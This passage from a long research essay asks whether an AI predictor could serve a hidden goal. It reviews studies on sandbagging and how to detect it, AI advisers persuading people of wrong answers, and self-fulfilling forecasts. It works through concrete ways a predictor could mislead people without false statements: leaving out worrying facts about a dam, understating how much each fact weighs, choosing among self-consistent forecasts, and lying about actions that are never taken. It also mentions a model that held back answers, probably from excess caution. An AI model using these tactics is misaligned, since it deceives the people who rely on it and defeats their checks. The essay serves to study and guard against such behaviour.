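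Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept it under suspicion, and the comparison model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the winning moves. The blue team reached two correct verdicts out of five, which is worse than chance.

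Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Developers could train every model on correct demonstrations before testing it, without first working out which models were sandbagging. This seems sensible where correct demonstrations exist, but the training may have to cover every kind of task on which a model might sandbag. Training Cedar on a demonstration from one test usually restored its performance on others. Oak underperformed on one kind of task, and demonstrations from other tests didn't help. A predictor with a hidden goal would probably be more like Oak, since it would have no reason to underperform on questions that didn't affect the goal.

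Both sandbaggers may also have been unusually easy to restore. Finke and colleagues found that the methods they tested recovered withheld knowledge fairly easily from earlier test models, but recovered much less from a model they had built to resist.

### Scoring worse than a guess

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. One solution is to show a patient a series of pictures, then show pairs of pictures and ask which one in each pair was in the series. A patient who remembers nothing will guess and get about 50 out of 100 right. The probability of getting 35 or fewer by guessing is about 0.002, so a score of 35 suggests that the patient recognises the right answers and is avoiding them.

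The test only catches people who give so many wrong answers that they score below chance. Someone who remembers every picture and deliberately gets half of the questions wrong scores 50% and looks like an honest guesser. Cacioli (2026) acknowledges in *Below-Chance Blindness* that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking, and then tries the method on language models.

Cacioli gave three small models 500 questions in each of four subjects and told them to underperform deliberately. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. The lowest score any model got in any subject was 15.6%, still above chance. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, got worse, largely by favouring options E and F, which made up 58% of its answers. In physics, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on the questions where E was correct.

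The test missed this underperformance because the model wasn't steering away from right answers. The other two models did steer away from them when Cacioli told them to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct. They scored well below chance in most subjects, and as low as 2.4%.

The order of the options might have explained the preference for E and F, so Cacioli rotated the options in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama-3-8B still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72.1% of the questions whose correct answer was now at E and on 4.3% of those whose correct answer was now at A. The pattern was weaker for individual questions, where the model gave the same letter before and after the rotation only 37% of the time. Cacioli had decided in advance that 50% would be evidence of a fixed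 preference for position.

Cacioli suggests checking how unevenly a model spreads its answers across the letters. This would have exposed Llama-3-8B, but that was the only one of the three models that followed the instruction. Nobody knows how often the check would wrongly flag an honest model. A model that chose its wrong answers by their content wouldn't show this unevenness.

### From test questions to open research

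Training on a correct demonstration requires a correct answer, which the researcher doesn't have. She could use older research questions that people have since settled, but Oak's case suggests this might not get the predictor to reveal its answer to a new one. Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for tasks where people can judge an answer they couldn't produce. But judging a research idea may take the year of work she was hoping to save.

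The below-chance test could be partly adapted. A laboratory might collect 100 pairs of approaches that it had compared without publishing the results, and ask the predictor which of each pair did better. But a score of 35 would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than in a memory test, because an honest predictor wouldn't be guessing. If it relied on published work, it could do worse than chance when the results had surprised the whole field. A selective sandbagger might also answer all 100 questions honestly and be dishonest only on the question that mattered.

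Careful reading seems unlikely to make up for the lack of known answers to check against. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026), human auditors with the full record of a project did not do significantly better than chance at telling whether someone had deliberately corrupted the project.

Probes don't need a correct answer, so they might transfer more easily. But they are meant to detect deception, and a predictor can leave out an idea without saying anything it considers false. The red team chose some of its tests partly because a model can play a game badly without lying. The probes did not reveal Oak's sandbagging.

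I think the most promising comparison is the one OpenAI used, between a model's work on the same task under two descriptions.

The researcher could ask about her four approaches twice, once as a safety question and once as if for another purpose. Since the answers are probabilities, she could compare them directly without having to grade them. The method fails if the predictor recognizes the disguised version as a safety question, or if it withholds the same answer both times.

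It is also unclear how closely any of these models resembles one that sandbags for its own ends. Cacioli told models to underperform but gave them no goal for doing so, and they could comply just by favouring one answer letter. A predictor whose goal was to stop the lie detector from being built would have to keep a particular idea from the researcher, so its errors would depend on what the answers said. The below-chance test might work better on such a predictor, but only if it misbehaved during the test.

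Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform by reflex. A predictor with a hidden goal might instead have to work out which answers mattered and how to weaken them, and investigators might be able to see that reasoning. But the predictor could also adapt to attempts to expose it, which a reflex can't do. Astra is more like such a predictor in one respect, because nobody is known to have told it to hold back or deliberately trained it to. Still, the most likely explanation for its holding back is too much caution.

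### What silence alone could cost

LawZero's founder, Bengio (2025), accepts in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that an honest predictor may withhold some knowledge even if the design works, but claims that it will not lie. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when its overseers can't check.

In Bengio's argument, the predictor sorts statements into true, false and unknown. Its training examples are all statements whose truth is certain, and most follow from other things it has been given. With enough data and computing power, it should learn to call a statement true only if the statement can be deduced. It might learn to call true everything it can deduce, or only what people could deduce with their own methods. In the second case, it will sometimes say "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer,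 but its confident answers will still be right. To cover uncertain events, Bengio turns them into statements about probability that are either true or false, such as "the chance of this harm is between 90% and 95%".

The guarantee holds only in the limit of ample data and computing power. The withholding it allows also comes from how the predictor generalises, not from a motive, so a predictor with a hidden goal might do worse. But suppose the guarantee held, and the predictor could serve its goal only by saying "unknown". Bengio considers this sufficient for safety, since people can treat an unknown risk as a reason not to act, but in research, not acting can also do harm.

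If the predictor answers honestly, the safety researcher picks the best approach and has a 40% chance of success. If it says "unknown" to all four questions and she picks at random, her chance falls to 17.5%. The predictor could do more damage by truthfully giving 10% for each of the three weaker approaches and saying "unknown" only for the best. If she then avoids the unknown one, her chance falls to 10%, the same as if the predictor had lied and called the best approach hopeless. But she might try the unknown approach instead, which would give her the same 40% chance as an honest answer.

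Even if withholding an answer only delays a discovery, the delay can matter. Suppose a researcher has four possible methods for detecting when AI systems lie, each takes a year to try, and only one works. An honest answer from the predictor lets her find it in one year, while trying them in random order takes two and a half years on average. In the meantime, people go on using AI systems without a way to tell when they are lying.

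If a predictor withholds every answer, a researcher who keeps looking elsewhere is no worse off than if she had never had it. The harm is greater if her laboratory has cut back its own research because the predictor is usually so good. Asking a second system would help, as it helped the OpenAI researcher who gave up on Astra, but only if that system knows the answer and has no reason to withhold it too.

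## Could its explanations lead people to the wrong decision?

People usually want reasons along with a probability, which gives a predictor with a hidden goal another way to influence them. Its explanation might contain false statements, or only true ones chosen because they favour one conclusion. It might also be a fluent rationale that played no part in producing the answer, so a reader who checks it learns little about the answer.

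### A misleading explanation without a false sentence

Imagine a town council that has to decide whether to repair an old dam. It will pay for the repairs if the dam has at least a 10% chance of failing within thirty years. One in ten dams of this age and design fails in that time, so the odds of failure start at 1 to 9. The predictor knows seven more facts about this particular dam. Three are reassuring (engineers enlarged the spillway, for example), and each of them halves the odds. Four are worrying (water is seeping through the wall faster than before), and each of them doubles the odds. If the facts bear on the risk independently, the odds come to

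1/9 × (1/2)³ × 2⁴ = 2/9

which is a probability of about 18%, so the council should repair the dam. But if the predictor's hidden goal favours leaving the dam alone, it can mention only the three reassuring facts. A reader who combines those with the record of similar dams gets odds of 1 to 72, or about 1.4%.

A fact-checker who goes through this explanation sentence by sentence will find no errors. She would notice the omission only if she already knew about the seepage or knew to ask. She can't object to leaving things out in general, because any explanation of a readable length leaves most things out. But a dishonest predictor would pick facts that push the reader the way it prefers, rather than the facts that matter most to the answer, as an honest one would.

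### How often a wrong adviser persuades people

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that provide some of the best evidence on whether people notice bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question, told it to argue for that answer as effectively as it could, and allowed it to say false things. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

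On the first four questions, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it changed the participant's mind.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback after each question | Helpful adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
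| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, some of whom had an adviser that was right half the time. The last two come from a third experiment with 420 students, about half of whom talked to the adviser while the rest saw only a line stating its answer. In this experiment the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, whatever it had done before. Students who learned the right answer after each question became wary of an adviser that kept giving wrong answers. Those who got no feedback did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance.

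When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they found that the AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. They estimate that the advantage of arguing for the right answer was about 17 percentage points for someone who had been 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point for someone who had been 50% confident. People tend to consult a predictor about things they don't know, so this advantage wouldn't protect them much. Expertise didn't seem to help either, since students who rated themselves as knowing more physics or logic were no harder to mislead.

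A fourth experiment, with 263 decision-makers, compared GPT-5 as an adviser with human participants given the same instructions to persuade. GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and the humans 65%. On the last question, the humans succeeded 65% of the time when they were right and only 33% when they were wrong. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a smaller gap that might be due to chance. The human advisers were at a disadvantage, though, because they were amateurs who often had to defend an answer they didn't understand.

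In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Studies of this kind typically instruct the model to persuade, as Jones and colleagues did, so they measure what a system can do when asked and don't show that a predictor would try to persuade anyone.

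The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments also used crude methods. When a model had to defend a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations. Of all 3,563 conversations, including those with human advisers, only 51 contained misleading statements without any false ones. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about outright lies, but very little about explanations like the one the town council received. Such explanations may be hard to police, because the human coders agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they looked for.

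Even people who realised that an adviser was unreliable couldn't tell why. After four wrong answers in a row, participants thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely. A council that noticed its predictor's mistake might likewise blame poor data and keep using the predictor.

### Explanations that did not produce the answer

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text may not be a record of how they reached the answer, though it is easy to read it as one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that such text can be a poor guide to what the model computed, and they tested how it affects readers.

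Researchers recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each one eight problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with four right and four wrong answers from the model DeepSeek R1. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and participants earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group something different alongside the answers.

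| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so the arguments played no part in producing the answer. Yet in 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for R1's own reasoning. They apparently judged an explanation by how well it read, which gives them no defence against a rationale that a predictor made up afterwards.

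Palod and colleagues also conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures support this less well. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of 4 or even 7 points could easily be chance.

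An explanation can mislead people even when nobody has asked the system to be persuasive. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final choice. The explanations showed only how much each piece of information about the student had counted towards the suggestion. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among those who had no experience with AI and got the explanation as written text, the figures were 77% if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. The text made them much more willing to follow the AI but barely helped them tell when it was right.

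Most participants can't have read the explanations closely. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of them as an attention test, and 87% of the people shown it failed. However, the AI had agreed with these people's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. If the mere presence of an explanation reassures people, a predictor may not need a subtle one.

### Feedback on outcomes

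Prompt feedback may not protect people from a predictor with a hidden goal. It cut the success of Jones and colleagues' unhelpful adviser from 48% to 21% among people who had been confident and right, but that adviser was wrong every time. A predictor with a hidden goal would have reason to answer ordinary questions well and mislead people only on the pivotal ones, which makes it more like the helpful adviser on the fifth question. That adviser talked 67% of people out of a correct answer with feedback, compared with 38% without it.

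So feedback may make a selective liar more persuasive by confirming that all its earlier claims were true. The effect could be smaller than these figures suggest, because the other experiments gave only weak evidence that a good record raises trust. People mostly trusted the AI from the start and lost trust when they saw it fail. For a decision like the council's, feedback would also come much too late.

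### Shorter explanations and arguments on both sides

The council could instead ask for less explanation. In the third experiment, advisers who could only state an answer persuaded 17% of participants of a falsehood, compared with 42% for advisers who could discuss it. But shorter answers also give people less information to use. On the first four questions, without feedback, participants resisted false answers better than true ones if they discussed them, but not if they saw only the answer.

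An explanation's format matters as well as its length. Spillner and colleagues showed people the same information as highlighting in a table, as a bar chart or as text. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds that someone would switch to the AI's answer by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 5, while highlighting had no clear effect. These estimates are very rough, and the text and bar charts were tested in a later round that used a different AI. Still, a plain format probably gives a predictor less room for rhetoric.

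A standard list of topics would do more to prevent omissions. If the council required every report on a dam to cover seepage, the predictor would have to mention the seepage or say something false about it. This works for dams because engineers know what belongs on the list. Such a list would be much harder to write for a question nobody had asked before.

The council could also require the predictor to argue both sides, which gave the best results in Palod and colleagues' experiment. But the model that wrote those arguments had no known stake in the answer. A predictor with a hidden goal could write a strong case for its preferred conclusion and a weak one against it. The council would do better to get the opposing case from a separate system or an engineer with access to the same data.

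### Warnings about manipulation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, an interface that warns people while an AI is trying to manipulate them. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The chatbot had instructions to steer them covertly towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic. These participants could open a reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

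Without the warnings, people's agreement with the harmful belief rose by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. With them, it rose by 3.3 points, or 78% less. This is a large effect, but everyone in the experiment talked to the same manipulative chatbot. It is therefore hard to know whether the warnings helped people recognise manipulation or would have made them distrust any advice, even from an honest chatbot.

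The interface also had unusually good information, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and DISARM took its warnings from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried working without the plan, two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other only moderately. A language model that read the same replies agreed with them barely more than chance would predict. A predictor with a hidden goal wouldn't reveal its plan, so someone would have to detect manipulation from the text alone. And an explanation can leave out the seepage without using flattery, false urgency or any other tactic that a detector could find.

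### Getting a model to report what it believes

If the predictor told the council its own estimate of the dam's condition, nobody would need to study its wording. Getting a model to do this is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It is difficult because a model trained on inspectors' reports can learn two ways to answer whether a dam is sound. It might give its own estimate, or it might predict what an inspector would write. The two answers agree whenever the inspectors are right, so those cases can't show which method the model has learned. They differ when an inspector would miss a crack that the model can infer from other data, which is also when the model's own estimate would be most useful.

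LawZero tries to separate the two ways of answering through contextualisation. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results enter the data as facts, and everything else as claims. Users who want the predictor's own estimate of whether a dam is sound can then ask about "the dam is sound" rather than "an inspector said the dam is sound".

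A predictor might get little practice with direct statements of fact, because most writing about dams consists of sources' claims. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the explainer, the component that proposes intermediate statements, to include "the dam is sound" among the possible explanations whenever a source claims that it is. Training then pushes the predictor to assign a probability to the fact itself, based on how well that fact explains what the sources said. Bengio and colleagues assume this habit would carry over to subjects with few confirmed facts, but they say that assumption still needs testing.

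They also acknowledge that the problem is only partly solved. Their method can reach a belief only if the predictor can express it in language. A network may represent something about the dam that matches no statement the explainer could propose, and then no question would reveal it. Asking in the right form also doesn't guarantee an honest answer, because a predictor with a hidden goal could understand that the council wanted the predictor's own estimate and still give a false one.

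### Reasons with probabilities attached

LawZero's design has a further safeguard against false answers. The predictor has to give a probability for each reason in its explanation, and these have to be consistent with the probability of the conclusion. Suppose it gives the dam a 1% chance of failing, on the grounds that engineers enlarged the spillway. It also gives a 95% probability that they did enlarge it, and puts the chance of failure at 10% if they did and 40% if they didn't. Those figures imply an overall chance of about 12%, so the stated reason doesn't support the 1% estimate. Training penalises such mismatches, which should discourage explanations that merely sound good. Ordinary language models don't have to meet this requirement when they explain their answers.

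The rule also makes omissions riskier for the predictor. Its probability is supposed to reflect everything it knows, whether or not the explanation mentions it. If it told the council 1.4% and somebody then asked about seepage, it would have to deny that the seepage had increased, which an engineer could check, or claim that the increase made almost no difference. This safeguard depends on somebody asking. The predictor could also give the honest 18% and surround it with the three reassuring facts. That would be consistent, because the 18% already takes those facts into account. The council would still repair the dam if it followed its 10% rule, but it might not if it went by the overall impression.

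A more careful predictor could mislead the council without leaving anything out. It could list all seven facts and say that each worrying one raises the odds of failure by 65%, when in truth it doubles them. The odds would then be

1/9 × (1/2)³ × 1.65⁴ ≈ 0.103

which is a probability of 9.3%, just low enough for the council to cancel the repairs. Every fact in the explanation is true and the reasons support the conclusion. The council could find the error only by getting an independent estimate of how much each of these facts matters.

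Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety case doesn't depend on catching every such explanation. In their view, a predictor that caused serious harm would have to distort its answers in a coordinated way, which training penalizes and never rewards. But their argument is about harms that need many distorted answers or very large distortions, while four modest distortions would lead the council to cancel the repairs.

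## Could it choose which future comes true by predicting it?

An engineer can check a predictor's forecast of seepage in a dam because the forecast doesn't affect the water. But forecasts can change what people do. Depositors, for example, can panic at one forecast about their bank and stay calm at another. How far a predictor with a hidden goal could exploit these performative predictions depends partly on how many different forecasts would come true once people heard them.

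### Forecasts that stay true once people hear them

Suppose a predictor announces a probability *p*, people react, and the event then has some new probability. The answer is self-consistent if the new probability is also *p*:

P(event given that the answer is *p*) = *p*

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this idea to an old debate about whether anyone can predict social events when a public prediction may fulfil or defeat itself. Robert Merton's 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy was part of that debate. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon separately, answered the sceptics by proving that a correct public prediction exists as long as people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction".

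For a yes-or-no event, the proof can be shown on a graph whose curve plots the resulting probability, up the side, against the announced probability, along the bottom. Self-consistent answers are where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two probabilities are equal there. The resulting probability can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

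The health agency from the earlier example does have a jump in its response, because it runs a vaccination campaign only when the forecast is at least 20%. Suppose the risk of an outbreak is 30% without a campaign and 5% with one. Then no forecast can be right, because any forecast of 20% or more triggers a campaign that lowers the risk to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves the risk at 30%.

### A startup with three correct forecasts

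Other questions have more than one right answer. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 80% answer is unstable, because if the oracle started slightly above it and kept revising its forecast to match people's reactions, it would end up at 90%, and if it started slightly below, it would end up at 10%.

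When a forecast *p* is self-consistent, the event happens with probability *p*, so the expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

| Forecast | Successes to expect among 1,000 such startups | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 800 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 900 | 0.09 |

A predictor with the goal of making the startup fail could answer 10%, and one with the goal of making it succeed could answer 90%. An auditor who examined a thousand such forecasts would find perfect calibration and the same Brier score either way. False answers to the health agency make the predictor slightly less accurate, but these forecasts are all right, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the goal.

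A second forecaster would help only if it made its forecast before the first one became public. Once the investors have read the first forecast of 10%, a second forecaster that is given this information should also forecast 10%.

The forecast needs a lot of influence for this to work. Heitzig writes that there are usually several self-consistent answers, but that seems too strong. For 10% and 90% both to be self-consistent, raising the forecast from 10% to 90% has to raise the real chance by an average of one point for each point added to the forecast. If each added point always raises the real chance by less than that, there is only one self-consistent answer. Forecasts of bank runs and fundraising might meet the condition, because what each person should do depends on what they expect everyone else to do. A forecast of next year's harvest probably wouldn't have enough influence on the harvest.

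### When exaggeration improves the score

Even a predictor that cares only about its score has a reason to prefer some futures to others. In the startup example, it would avoid 80%, which is as honest as the other two answers but has the highest expected penalty. If the only choices were 10% and 80%, it would choose 10%, and the startup would probably fail.

It might also score better by lying. Suppose another startup has only one self-consistent answer, 80%, and each point added to the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the real chance of success. If the predictor says 80%, its expected penalty is 0.16. If it says 95%, the real chance rises to about 84%. The forecast is then 11 points too high, but the expected penalty falls to 0.149 because the outcome is more certain.

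*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a proper rule under which no other forecast ties with the honest one. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a case where that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but another forecast scores better.

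The Brier score shows why. The penalty for an exaggeration grows with the square of its size, while the gain from making the outcome more certain at first grows in proportion to its size, so for a small exaggeration the gain is larger. An exception is a self-consistent answer of 50%, where a small change in either direction barely affects how certain the outcome is. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such exceptions are rare. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10 percentage points were common.

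"Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules" shows that, for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's effect on the outcome is limited, a scoring rule can make the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. The paper also proves that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

An auditor is more likely to catch exaggeration than a choice between self-consistent answers, because with exaggeration, events forecast at 95% would happen only 84% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that some other ways of training or rewarding forecasters, including prediction markets, lead to answers that are self-consistent or nearly so. These methods would remove the exaggeration, but some questions would still have several self-consistent answers.

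### Forecasts for each possible action

The health agency could avoid its problem by asking how likely an outbreak is if it runs a campaign and how likely one is if it doesn't. The honest answers are 5% and 30%. Both stay true whatever the agency decides, because the forecast could affect the outbreak only through that decision, and each question already specifies it.

The agency will learn the outcome of only one of the two actions. A predictor that wanted to prevent the campaign could say that the risk is 30% without it and 28% with it. The agency would probably decide that two points weren't worth the expense. Outbreaks would then happen 30% of the time, so every forecast that the agency could check would be accurate, and nobody would find out that a campaign would have reduced the risk to 5%.

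A predictor might tell such lies just to improve its score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good outcome and can choose between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. If the predictor is honest, she takes the first action, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, she takes the second, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss. The false forecast doesn't affect the predictor's score, because it concerns an action that she didn't take.

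Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can reliably prevent this for a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike. The decision-maker could sometimes choose at random, which would test the forecasts for every action, but then a health agency would have to skip some campaigns it believed in. She could also reward the predictor according to how well things turned out, but she would have to specify in advance how much she valued every outcome. That is one of the hard problems people hope to avoid by using a predictor instead of an agent.

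The actions also have to be described in enough detail. In another of Hudson's examples, a professor asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several nearby restaurants but doesn't say what he would order. The predictor can still affect the outcome. For example, if it forecasts that he won't enjoy the meal, he might order a cheap dish.

### How people respond to AI predictions

How much AI predictions influence people's behaviour is partly an empirical question. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box contained $1. The second contained $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both.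 The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

In the first study, 41% of participants still gave up the dollar and took only the second box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second study, the figures were 42–45% with the AI and 15% with a random process. No AI had predicted anything in either study, and nobody had told participants that the supposed predictor was accurate.

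Predictions by humans can have the same effect. In the third study, 303 people made imaginary decisions, such as whether to attend a job interview after another company had decided whether to hire them based on a prediction of whether they would attend. Participants gave up the extra opportunity, such as the interview, in 11% of cases with no prediction, 27% with a prediction by an AI and 37% with one by a human expert.

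The fourth study comes closest to showing a prediction that makes itself true. Naito and Shirado had 201 people make the box choice five times. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only the second box, and for the other half, it always predicted both. Participants saw each prediction after choosing. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which the researchers describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

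The whole rise came from people the AI always expected to take both boxes. A simpler explanation for their behaviour is that their second box was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had a good reason to take both next time. People in the other group earned at least $3 every time, and their choices stayed about the same. The study shows that a prediction can come true by changing what people earn, but it doesn't show that people do what was forecast because they have read the forecast.

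A predictor with a hidden goal could still make some outcomes happen by predicting them. If a lender refuses credit to people who are predicted to default, the refusal may push some of them into default, even though they never see the prediction.

### An accurate model that harms patients

Doctors face a similar risk when they use forecasts to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But they are the patients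 it would have helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survived for six months. Without treatment, survival in the second group drops to 20%. A common measure of a medical model is how often it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The model looks better on this measure, rising from 60% to 71%, because more of the patients it predicted would die are dying.

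Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without extreme assumptions, and their simulations produce the same pattern with ordinary treatment effects. Their proofs cover a simple setting, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the new model divides patients into two groups. They don't report a real case of patients being harmed this way, but they mention that doctors use some real scores, such as one for small cell lung cancer, to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

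A calibration test would detect a change in this example, since the model still predicts 40% survival for patients whose survival rate is now only 20%. But a model that saved lives would also become miscalibrated, because fewer patients would die than it had predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if using it doesn't change patients' outcomes.

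Nobody in this example has a hidden goal, and the model only summarises old records. A predictor that took its own influence into account could do the same damage while making more accurate predictions. It could predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital's decision not to treat them would make the prediction correct. Measuring the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the harm, so the hospital would have to compare survival with and without the model.

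### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

As a remedy, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. The answer then can't affect the event it predicts, so there is only one honest forecast and the predictor can't choose between futures. Developers could also erase some answers unread and score the predictor only on those, so that it could never improve its score by influencing readers.

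Heitzig objects to later versions of this idea because the oracle's answer describes a world where nobody has read the forecast, and anyone reading it is no longer in that world. The founder's startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, but in Heitzig's model the chance falls to 31% once she and her investors have read the 40% forecast.

This objection is a good one when the outcome depends on what people believe, as it does for a startup or a bank. It matters much less to the health agency, which wants to know how likely an outbreak would be if it took no action. If the agency would run no campaign without a forecast, the correct forecast for a world where nobody reads it is 30%, which is the figure the agency needs. Scoring only the erased answers removes a reward for influence, but a predictor that already has a goal involving the outbreak might still lie to prevent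 a campaign, even if its score suffers.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson proposes asking at least two predictors about each possible action and scoring each one on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two predictors and the Brier penalty, the score is

score = rival's penalty − own penalty

A predictor now gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards an outcome that is easier to predict, because its rival's forecast becomes easier by the same amount.

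Suppose a decision-maker is choosing between an action with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. One predictor falsely puts the first action's chance at 20%, and the other honestly reports 50%. In one version of Hudson's scheme, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so she takes the first. The liar's expected penalty is 0.34 and the honest predictor's is 0.25, so the liar's expected score is 0.25 − 0.34 = −0.09. If both had told the same lie, they would have tied at zero, but either could have gained 0.09 by being honest instead.

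Hudson proves that when neither predictor can improve its score by changing its answers, the decision-maker takes the best action and both predictors are honest about that action. They may still be dishonest about the actions she doesn't take, as long as this doesn't change her decision. Hudson also shows that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only this kind of competition gives the guarantee, so developers shouldn't expect it to arise by accident.

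Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. When ordinary training could exploit the models' influence on decisions, the models became better at predicting the results of the actions the decision-maker took, but worse at predicting across all the actions. The decisions stopped improving early. With competitive training, both accuracy and decisions kept improving, and manipulation decreased in models that had already learned to manipulate.

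The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information, which different systems wouldn't. The simulation relaxed this a little by having one model produce two slightly different forecasts. A more serious limitation here is that the scheme assumes the predictors aim for a high score. Two predictors with the same hidden goal could both tell the agency that a campaign would be useless, and each would score zero, just as if both had been honest.

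### Giving the choice to audited code

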